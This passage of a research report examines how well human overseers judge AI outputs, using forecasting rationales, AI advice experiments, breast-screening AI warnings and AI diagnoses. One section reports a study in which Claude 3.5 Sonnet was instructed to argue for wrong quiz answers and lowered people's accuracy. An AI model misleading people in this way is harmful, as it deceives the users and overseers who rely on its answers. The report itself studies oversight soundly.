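An obvious remedy is to average several readers. If r is the correlation between two readers, the reliability of the average of k readers is

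reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r at 0.33, three readers give a reliability of 0.60 and ten give 0.83.

Averaging produced a similar gain when people graded intelligence reports. At the University of Melbourne, 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using the US intelligence community's own criteria for good analysis. Although they had practised together and agreed on how to interpret the criteria, a single grader's reliability was only 0.37, which is poor by the usual standards. Averaging three graders' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. These results are close to the formula's predictions of 0.64 and 0.90.

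Without the criterion on charts and other visual material, which graders applied inconsistently, three graders reached 0.76, about the same as six graders using the full list. In a discussion afterwards, some graders complained that the criteria encouraged box-ticking by giving credit for headings and neatly separated information. Nobody checked the grades against whether the reports' conclusions were true, so the exercise shows only that the graders could be consistent.

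The ACE data show that ratings can be highly consistent but far from accurate. The correlation of 0.07 already comes from an average of about 11 ratings per rationale, which by the formula should have a reliability of about 0.85. Working backwards from these figures gives a rough estimate of the correlations that panels of other sizes would have achieved.

| Readers averaged | Reliability | Expected correlation with accuracy |
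|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Using three readers instead of one is worthwhile because it raises the correlation by about a third, but adding readers beyond ten would raise it almost no further. Averaging removes individual readers' quirks but not their shared preferences. Length alone accounts for about 38% of the variation in the average ACE ratings, and a larger panel with the same preference would only measure that preference more precisely.

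## Human grading of AI forecasters' reasoning

AI systems now write rationales for thousands of forecasts that later resolve, so researchers could easily repeat the comparison by Karvetski and colleagues on these rationales. Nobody appears to have published a correlation between people's ratings of individual AI rationales, made before anyone knew the outcome, and the accuracy of the forecasts. Several studies have measured parts of the problem.

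### Prophet Arena's reasoning grades

The closest example is Prophet Arena, a benchmark introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025). Its questions come from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Every AI model receives the same news and market prices, then returns probabilities and a short rationale. The researchers scored 23 models and variants on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025.

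Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that was also one of the forecasters, graded the forecasters' reasoning on a sample of 100 events. It gave grades from 1 to 5 in five respects: how well the forecaster chose its sources, how much relevant evidence it drew from them, how well it combined and weighed that evidence, whether its probability followed from its reasoning, and whether it recognised uncertainties and counterarguments. Claude Sonnet 4's grades placed its own reasoning eighth out of eleven, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

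To check the grader, people scored 170 of the models' predictions on the same five criteria, without seeing which model wrote the reasoning or what grade it received. Their scores differed from the grader's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most models' average grades were between 3 and 4. If the grader gave 50% of the rationales a 4, 40% a 3 and 10% a 2, someone who marked every rationale 3 without reading it would always be within one point of the grader and would differ by only 0.6 on average. A correlation or a kappa could be used to detect such a rater, but Yang and colleagues report neither.

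Even perfect agreement would not show that either set of scores predicts accuracy. The average ACE ratings were consistent too, but their correlation with accuracy was only 0.07. To test whether the human scores predict accuracy, the researchers would have to compare them with the Brier scores of the same 170 predictions, which they do not report doing. That comparison would have about a 70% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, as in Team Dynamics, but only about a 15% chance of detecting one as small as in ACE.

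### Ranking models and judging single forecasts

Across models, better reasoning grades do go with better forecasts.

| Model | Reasoning grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 3.73 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
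| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The correlation between grade and accuracy in this table is 0.87, but much of it comes from the gap between the bottom three models and the rest. Among the other eight, the correlation is 0.61, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few models. Three of those eight are also the same model at different settings.

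More basically, a ranking like this is weak evidence because stronger models tend to write better and forecast better, so a grader who rewarded only polished prose could produce much the same order. An overseer also usually has one model and needs to know which of its answers to trust. Suppose one model averages a grade of 4 and is right 80% of the time, while another averages 3 and is right 60% of the time, but within each model the grades are unrelated to which answers are right. The grades would rank the two models correctly but wouldn't help an overseer decide which of the better model's answers to accept.

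High grades may also reflect good write-ups more than good ways of reaching a forecast. Yang and colleagues found that prompting twelve models and variants to set out their reasoning in a structured way did not significantly change the accuracy of the forecasts. They suggest that the prompt mainly produces a structured summary.

### Sound explanations with poor forecasts

A model can also explain correctly what a forecast should take into account, then fail to apply that in its own forecast. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams et al., 2025) calls this the "Execution Gap". The paper uses 71 types of forecasting task, each combining a series of past measurements with a text that should affect the forecast. In one, the text explains that zeros in the measurements come from maintenance periods, so the forecast should not treat them as evidence of a falling trend.

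The researchers described the correct effect of each text, and at least four of five human evaluators endorsed each description. Models then explained the effect and made a forecast. Three AI judges compared the models' explanations with the correct ones, and on a sample their verdicts matched people's 92% to 93% of the time (kappa 0.81 to 0.84). A forecast counted as improved if access to the text reduced its error by at least half.

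The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave a correct explanation and an improved forecast on 75% of tasks. Larger models rarely explained the effect wrongly, but even the largest sometimes explained it correctly without improving the forecast. Models never improved the forecast when their explanation was wrong.

This resembles the ACE result, where poor reasoning was a more dependable sign than good reasoning. But the benchmark's design partly guarantees it, because the benchmark uses tasks that nobody can forecast accurately without using the text. The judges also had the correct explanation, which an overseer would not have. Still, an overseer who reads only the argument would miss this kind of failure, and checking whether the number follows from the argument might catch it.

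### What people do with AI advice

In other experiments, people receive AI advice and then make or revise their own forecasts. Nobody rates the rationales in these studies, but the forecasts show how much the advice helped or misled people.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six questions in November 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 prompted to follow good forecasting practice. Others had a version prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. When asked the migration question directly, the first assistant overestimated the number of arrivals by 20% and the second by 471%.

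Users of either assistant nevertheless made errors 24% to 28% smaller than the control group's, with no significant difference between the two assistants. One question strongly influenced this result. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the careful assistant and 29% with the biased one. On the migrant question, users of the biased assistant did about as well as the control group, so they evidently did not fully adopt its wild estimate. It is unclear whether they recognised the estimate as wild or never asked for a number.

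In the experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and could then revise. On average, they moved 41% of the way towards advice from a personal AI system and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average, but people can improve in this way without being able to tell good advice from bad. If the advice is usually better than a person's first guess, moving 41% of the way towards all of it will help.

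A fairer test of discernment is to vary at random whether the AI system is right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a ten-question quiz that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with quiz takers and argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. People working alone got 70.2% right. Those who chatted with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

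In outcome-audit terms, the quiz takers had a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 55%. Since right and wrong arguments were equally likely, their overall accuracy was about 69%, no better than when they worked alone. With each further question, the share who went along with a wrong argument fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share who accepted a right one did not change significantly. Quiz takers went along with arguments more often when they contained words of absolute certainty, such as "completely". Claude had been instructed to mislead, whereas an overseer of a normal AI system would face mostly honest mistakes.

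The material for a direct test already exists. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies alongside expert and community forecasts, and tracks which questions have resolved. Researchers could have people rate the rationales for unresolved questions, then compare the ratings with the forecasts' accuracy once the outcomes are known.

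### Establishing thousands of outcomes

An audit needs about 1,600 outcomes to detect a correlation of 0.07, and having people write and resolve that many questions is expensive. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do both. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and 1,499 remained after filtering and deduplication. One filter checked whether an AI agent would later be able to find the answer.

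In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up what had happened. They disagreed on 131 questions, which then went to a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. An expert forecaster also resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

The expert found four mistakes in the 100. In two, the agents had recorded the wrong answer, and in the others they had answered a question they should have annulled because the data it relied on were unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions on their own, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform whose questions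 are written by people, has historically annulled about 8% of them, compared with an estimated 4% that needed annulling here.

Even a 5% error rate may do harm. Suppose the auditors in the earlier example of 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones recorded a random 5% of the outcomes the wrong way round.

| | True outcomes | 5% recorded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 85% |
| Specificity | 50% | 44% |
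| Positive predictive value | 87% | 83% |
| Correlation | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Specificity falls the most because right answers outnumber wrong ones. The auditors would record 40 right answers as wrong, and would count the overseer's correct approvals of 34 of them as mistakes. Detecting the correlation would take about 92 cases instead of about 66.

The problem grows as AI systems improve. If 95% of the answers were right, half of those recorded as wrong would actually be right, and these recording errors would make an overseer's true specificity of 50% appear to be about 33%.

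Auditors could recheck outcomes by hand, but they would need to include outcomes that agree with the overseer. Rechecking only the ones that contradict the overseer would remove errors that make the overseer look less accurate and keep errors that make the overseer look more accurate.

The resolver's errors may not be random. If an AI forecaster and an AI resolver rely on the same unreliable website, they can make the same mistake, and the wrong forecast is then scored as correct. In this study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the most accurate forecaster. This probably made little difference, since the hand-checked sample contained so few errors, but using different models for the two jobs would be safer.

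### Grading a forecaster as good as oneself

The people in most of these experiments were not expert forecasters, but even experts no longer have a clear advantage over the best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Working back from the p-value, the true gap could plausibly have been about six points in either direction. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the summer 2026 contest still individually beat every bot.

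The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on another benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledged this limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus result, because people and bots forecast during the same season.

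Suppose a human overseer and an AI system have equally good forecasting records. If the overseer puts the chance of an election upset at 30% and the AI puts it at 60%, the overseer has no more reason to reject the AI's forecast than to doubt their own. An overseer who approves only forecasts close to their own is grading the AI on agreement with them, not on accuracy.

Equal accuracy on average does not mean equal accuracy on every question, however. The overseer may know that a candidate has just withdrawn, or notice that the AI system has misread the rules for resolving the question. Differences of this kind are valuable even if nobody can tell who is right, because averaging two forecasts cancels some of their errors:

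Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4

If the overseer and the AI system each score 0.15 and their forecasts are always 20 percentage points apart, the average of their forecasts will score 0.14. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) considers ways to increase this benefit, such as instructing a model to predict whether human forecasts will be too high or too low and to adjust in the opposite direction.

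The simple average is therefore a benchmark for the overseer. Auditors could first record the overseer's own forecast, then show the overseer the AI system's forecast and rationale and ask which forecast to use. Choosing by coin toss would score 0.15 in this example. Reading the rationale would be worthwhile only if the overseer's choices scored better than the simple average's 0.14.

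## Radiologists ruling on AI warnings in breast screening

In breast cancer screening, unlike in forecasting, the decision being audited affects how soon the outcome is known. Radiologists who follow up an AI warning usually learn within weeks whether the woman has cancer, while those who dismiss one may wait years. However, screening programmes keep long records, and radiologists in several of them have now ruled on thousands of AI warnings.

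### From mammogram to outcome

Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) without seeing each other's opinion. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. If both radiologists find the images normal, the hospital tells the woman so. If either one flags something suspicious, two radiologists hold a *consensus discussion* to decide whether to *recall* her for further imaging, such as ultrasound. If suspicion remains after that, doctors take a tissue sample (a *biopsy*), and a pathologist examines it for cancer.

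When radiologists send a woman home, they learn the outcome later, if at all. She may develop an *interval cancer*, which doctors find after a clear result but before the next screening is due. Norway, for example, screens women every two years and counts cancers that appear within 24 months. Doctors find other missed cancers at the next screening. The problem of selective outcomes is therefore partly a problem of delay, provided that somebody links the later diagnoses to the earlier decisions.

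When an AI system flags an examination, the radiologists in the consensus discussion act as the system's overseers. They approve the warning if they recall the woman and reject it if they don't.

### How a Stockholm hospital treated AI flags

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at the Stockholm hospital, ran from April 2021 to June 2022. An AI program from Lunit acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists, who did not see its result when they first read the images. A flag from any of the three sent the examination to the consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the program's score and an outline of any area it had marked as suspicious.

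The program's flags led to the discovery of almost as many cancers as the two radiologists' flags together (246 compared with 250). But in the consensus discussion, radiologists treated the two kinds of flag very differently, according to a later analysis of 54,991 of the women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* both describe this analysis.

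| Who flagged the examination | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiologists recalled 86 of the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged, and 19 of those recalled (22%) had cancer. They recalled 263 of the 1,858 whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 9 of those recalled (3.4%) had cancer. Per flag, the AI warnings led to about twice as many detected cancers from a third as many recalls. With so few cancers, chance could just about explain that twofold difference (p is about 0.06), but not the difference in cancer rates among the recalled women.

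The examinations with two flags show the same pattern. When both radiologists flagged an examination and the AI did not, the radiologists recalled more than half of the women after discussion, and one in forty of those recalled had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, they recalled a smaller share of the women, but one in four of those recalled had cancer.

Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists in the discussion tended to dismiss AI-only flags because they knew two colleagues had already looked at the images and found nothing. The researchers also offer a more innocent explanation, quoted by AuntMinnie, that the AI may have been flagging signs less obvious to a radiologist.

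### Average yields and the marginal case

Economists use the same kind of comparison to look for discrimination. If women repay a bank's loans more often than men do, the bank may have held women to a higher standard. By this reasoning, the Stockholm radiologists demanded more evidence before acting on an AI flag than on a colleague's.

The inference is plausible but not certain, because a stricter standard affects borderline cases, while the yields are averages over all recalled women. Suppose the radiologists recalled every woman whose chance of cancer was at least 2%, regardless of whether the AI or a radiologist had flagged her. Suppose 86 of the AI-only flags carried a 22% chance of cancer and the other 1,800 a 0.5% chance, while 263 of the radiologist-only flags carried a 3.4% chance and the other 1,595 a 0.5% chance. These figures would reproduce the trial's results for both groups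 without any bias against the AI.

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,800 dismissed AI flags had carried a 5% chance of cancer. The radiologists would then have sent home women at greater risk than many of those they recalled because a colleague had flagged them. The recall rates and yields would be the same. The difference would appear only in the dismissed women's later diagnoses, which would include about 23 cancers instead of 9.

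Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe Hungarian clinics where an additional radiologist reviewed AI flags on women whom double reading had cleared. In routine use, the reviewers recalled 48 of 1,186 such women and found 11 cancers, a yield of 23% of recalls. This average combined very different yields for strong and weak flags. If the AI had flagged only its 457 most suspicious examinations, there would have been 24 recalls and 10 cancers found. The other 729 flags led to 24 recalls and one cancer, so the yield was 42% for the strongest flags and 4% for the weaker ones.

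Comparing hospitals gives a rough idea of what a more lenient standard might achieve. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at a German screening unit with a different AI program. Subtracting its double-reading results from its triple-reading results leaves 861 examinations that only the AI flagged. Radiologists recalled 149 of these women (17%), almost four times the Stockholm share, and 10 had cancer. That is about 12 cancers per 1,000 flags, hardly more than the 10 per 1,000 in Stockholm. The German program flagged a larger share of women, so its average flag may have been less likely to indicate cancer, and ten cancers are too few for a precise comparison. Still, the result does not suggest that the Stockholm radiologists were dismissing many correct warnings.

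### What became of women whom radiologists dismissed

The Stockholm researchers planned a follow-up at 23 months, which the last women reached in May 2024, but they do not appear to have published any interval-cancer results. The follow-up could show how many dismissed flags were right. It could not compare double reading with and without AI, because every woman had all three readers and a cancer that the AI helped to catch could not become an interval cancer.

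Researchers in Norway have already done this for flags raised by people rather than AI. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. Of the 911 interval cancers that appeared within two years, 117 (12.8%) were in women whose images radiologists had discussed and dismissed. Most of the others, 735, were in women whose images neither radiologist had flagged.

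The 12.8% does not mean that one dismissal in eight was a mistake. Radiologists dismissed 30,242 examinations, so an interval cancer followed about 4 in every 1,000 dismissals. The rate was 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had cleared at once. Dismissed women were therefore at higher risk, as one would expect, but still at low risk. A further 277 of them had a cancer that radiologists found at the next screening. Together, these records give something close to a full outcome audit of the consensus discussions:

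| | Cancer then or later | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 3,024 | 16,756 | 19,780 |
| Dismissed | 394 | 29,848 | 30,242 |

Sensitivity is about 88% and specificity about 64%. These figures are approximate because about a fifth of the women had no later screening in the data, and some of the later cancers had probably not started to grow at the first screening. For simplicity, the table also counts 148 recalled women as cancer-free because doctors found their cancers only later.

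At the Norwegian rate for dismissed human flags, about 7 interval cancers would follow Stockholm's 1,800 AI-only dismissals and about 6 would follow its 1,595 radiologist-only dismissals. Even if the radiologists had missed 14 cancers among the AI-only flags, twice the expected number, the difference between 14 and 6 could still be due to chance.

Proving a double standard would take far more, about 62 cancers among the dismissed AI flags. If more than 3.4% of those flags were cancers, the radiologists must have dismissed some AI flags that were riskier than some of the human flags they acted on. At the Norwegian rate, however, the whole trial would produce only about 100 interval cancers. In Britain, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* found that another AI system flagged about 40% of the examinations that preceded interval cancers (152 of 379).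 A similar share in Stockholm would yield at most about 40 cancers. Including cancers found at the next screening would help considerably, since doing so in Norway more than tripled the number of cancers known to have followed a dismissal.

Auditors could also get answers sooner by offering a more sensitive scan to a random sample of women whose AI warnings radiologists dismissed. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women with clear mammograms whom an AI system rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The trial was designed to improve screening, but auditors could use the same kind of scan to find out within weeks whether a dismissed warning had been right.

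### How well interval cancers serve as outcomes

An interval cancer does not prove that radiologists overlooked something. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine 119 screening examinations from Switzerland that preceded interval cancers. In 82 of them (69%), the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in retrospect. They knew that each woman had later developed cancer, so hindsight may have made them more likely to see signs in the other 37.

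An AI warning can be wrong even if the woman later develops cancer, because the AI may have marked the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) compared an AI system's markings with the places where 46 interval cancers later appeared. The system had marked the correct place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. An auditor who only checked whether flagged women developed cancer would have counted all 27 warnings as correct. The Stockholm researchers checked the locations of the 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, and all of them matched.

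A short follow-up can also make correct warnings look like false alarms. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes an evaluation in which one radiologist and an AI system together identified 349 women with cancer. The original screening had found 282 of these cancers, another 29 were interval cancers, and 38 were found later. An audit based only on the original screening would therefore have counted nearly a fifth of the correct recalls as mistakes.

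Even a positive biopsy does not show whether the woman benefited from the diagnosis. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. This *overdiagnosis* is a particular concern with ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

### Accepted and declined warnings in Germany

Radiologists in Stockholm judged AI flags together, after their colleagues had read the images. In PRAIM, a much larger German study, individual radiologists received prompts from the AI system to reconsider their own verdicts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, in which 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women at 12 sites. The radiologists could choose for each examination whether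 to use a viewer with AI support.

The viewer had a "safety net" for the examinations that the AI rated most suspicious, about 1.5% of the total. A radiologist first read the images without this feature. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning. This order is useful for an audit because it preserves the radiologist's verdict before the AI could influence it.

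The viewer showed warnings in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them (48%). These cases went to a consensus discussion, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every eleven warnings shown. Radiologists acted on these warnings far more often than on the AI-only flags in Stockholm. The German system issued warnings much more selectively, so each one deserved more attention, and the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean the German radiologists were more trusting.

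Radiologists declined the other 1,156 warnings, and how many of those were right is unknown. Eisemann and colleagues call this an open question, which they intend to study after two to three years of follow-up. No such results appear to have been published. The answer matters a great deal to any judgment of the radiologists:

| If this share of declined warnings was right | Cancers among them | Radiologists' sensitivity |
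|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 94% |
| 5% | 58 | 78% |
| 19% | 219 | 48% |

The last row shows the result if declined warnings were right as often as accepted ones, in which case the radiologists would have been no better than chance at telling right warnings from wrong ones. The table counts every accepted warning that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis as wrong. However, the consensus discussion dismissed about half of the accepted warnings, and some of those women may later be found to have had cancer.

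Eisemann and colleagues already have data that would be useful for the follow-up. The AI system also scored the examinations that radiologists read in an ordinary viewer, and 3,140 of these would have triggered the safety net. No radiologist saw those results, so later diagnoses in this group would show how often the AI was right when its warnings could not affect the radiologists' decisions.

### When the AI called an examination normal

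The German AI system also tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them and could disagree. Among the women screened with AI support, radiologists sent 8,032 of these examinations to a consensus discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls, 82 biopsies and 20 cancer diagnoses. That is about 95 recalls for every cancer diagnosed, compared with about 7 across all the women screened with AI support.

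Whether those 20 cancers justified the recalls depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against the worry and expense of a false alarm. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the results if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower, compared with 2.5%.

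The figures are also weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less watchful. In the group with AI support, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI classified as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the group without AI support, where the viewer they used for their report did not show the tag, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. In both groups, radiologists sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus discussion. The lower detection rate with AI support could be due to *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. But the difference is only borderline statistically significant, and radiologists chose which viewer to use, so the examinations in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

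The same freedom of choice weakens the study's main result. Some radiologists preferred to read the normal-tagged examinations with AI support and the rest without it, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. In their review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) note that the larger and more precise gains in cancer detection come from studies without random assignment, as one would expect if differences between the groups were inflating the benefit.

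### A test with every outcome known

Researchers can avoid the wait by giving radiologists old mammograms from women whose later health is on record. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, did this with 758 examinations from another Stockholm hospital. Half of the women developed cancer within two years. Three radiologists did double reading and consensus discussions without AI, then repeated both at least six weeks later with help from an earlier-calibrated version of Lunit's program.

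| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI support, the radiologists raised 71 fewer false alarms and caught 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but they missed 39 that they had caught without it. After seeing the AI's results, individual readers changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. About two-thirds of the changes to normal were correct.

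This looks like the pattern in the Stockholm trial, where radiologists accepted the program's negative results more readily than its warnings, but here the program also had many more chances to clear examinations the readers had flagged than to flag ones they had cleared. The readers had flagged 59% of examinations on their own, and the program flagged only 36%. The unusual number of cancers had probably made the readers more suspicious from the start. When other radiologists read the same images in ordinary screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. Unlike the screening trials, the experiment has complete outcomes, but its readers made their judgments in unusual conditions.

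### What a randomised trial of AI support measures

The best evidence that AI can improve screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

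Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the comparison group (73.8%), according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim that screening with AI is at least about as safe as double reading, with much less work for radiologists.

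These interval cancers reflect the performance of the whole arrangement, including the AI's scores, the number of readers and how the radiologists responded to the AI's marks, so they don't show how well the radiologists judged those marks. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the arrangement finds 80 of them. The AI might have marked 75, with the radiologists accepting every correct mark and finding another 5 cancers. Or it might have marked 90, with the radiologists rejecting 15 of the correct marks and finding 5 other cancers. Screening would perform equally well in both cases, but in the second the radiologists would be rejecting a sixth of the AI's correct marks.

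Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that the researchers are now running the same AI on the comparison group's mammograms. This will let them compare how radiologists with and without AI handled examinations that received similar scores. Examinations with a score of 10 should be the most informative, because two radiologists read them in both groups. The comparison will still be imperfect because radiologists in the AI group knew which examinations were high-risk, and that alone could have made them more suspicious. To measure directly how well radiologists judged the AI's markings, the researchers would need a record of which markings each radiologist accepted or rejected, matched to the site of any cancer found later.

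## Physicians' ratings of AI diagnoses and the final diagnosis

A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has breast cancer. Many other diagnoses are never confirmed so clearly, because the patient recovers or the doctor treats the most likely cause and stops looking. Researchers who want to score physicians' ratings of AI diagnoses therefore have to decide what counts as the final diagnosis, and make sure the physicians didn't know that diagnosis when they gave their ratings.

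### A Boston clinic's diagnoses after eight weeks

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) collected most of the data an outcome audit needs. The study tested AMIE, which Google built on its Gemini language models. Between April and November 2025, patients at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers sent the transcript, including the list, to the doctor the patient was about to see. Ninety-eight patients completed both the chat and the appointment.

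Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists read the patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. They had not seen AMIE's output. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included that final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases (about 75%) and first in 55 (56%).

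The wait makes this a better reference than an opinion given on the day, but the reference is not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. In 35 of those, no specialist was involved either, and the final diagnosis was the treating doctor's best guess. That doctor may have read AMIE's list. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain and the doctor then wrote "muscle strain" in the record, the panel would probably accept it and count AMIE as right. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the 52 cases without a confirming test than in the 46 with one, as we would expect if this happened. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and complaints that need no test may also be easier to diagnose.

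### Which ratings came before the answer

Several groups of physicians judged AMIE's work, but not all of them did so without the final diagnosis.

| Who judged | What they judged | Did they know the final diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven supervising physicians | Safety of the live chat | No |
| Treating doctors | Usefulness of the transcript and summary | No |
| Two members of the diagnosis panel | Whether AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis | Yes |
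| Eight evaluators, three per patient | Quality of the diagnoses and treatment plans | Not stated |

The two panel members produced the accuracy figures by comparing the AI's list of diagnoses with the known final diagnosis, so their ratings do not test whether a physician could have recognised a good list before that diagnosis was known. The supervisors judged the chats before then, but they never needed to stop one, so their record cannot show whether they would have recognised a dangerous chat.

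The treating doctors' reactions look more promising, because the doctors answered a survey after seeing the patient, when many diagnoses must still have been open. They returned surveys for 60 patients, but had not had a chance to read AMIE's material for 16 of them. In the other 44 cases, they called the material helpful 33 times and agreed 28 times that they trusted the information. Researchers could compare each answer with the patient's final diagnosis, though Brodeur and colleagues do not report doing so. Researchers would probably learn little from the comparison, because doctors disagreed with the statement about trust in only one case and, if AMIE did as well for these patients as for the rest, only four or five of the 44 lists of possible diagnoses were wrong. The doctors were also rating a patient history as much as a diagnosis, and a good history is useful even when the suggested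 causes are wrong.

A more useful question in the same survey asked each doctor for a numbered list of possible diagnoses. Auditors could use the answers to check whether doctors who had read AMIE's list kept its correct suggestions and dropped its wrong ones. They would have to exclude the 35 cases in which the doctor's own diagnosis became the final one, because the doctor is right by definition in those cases.

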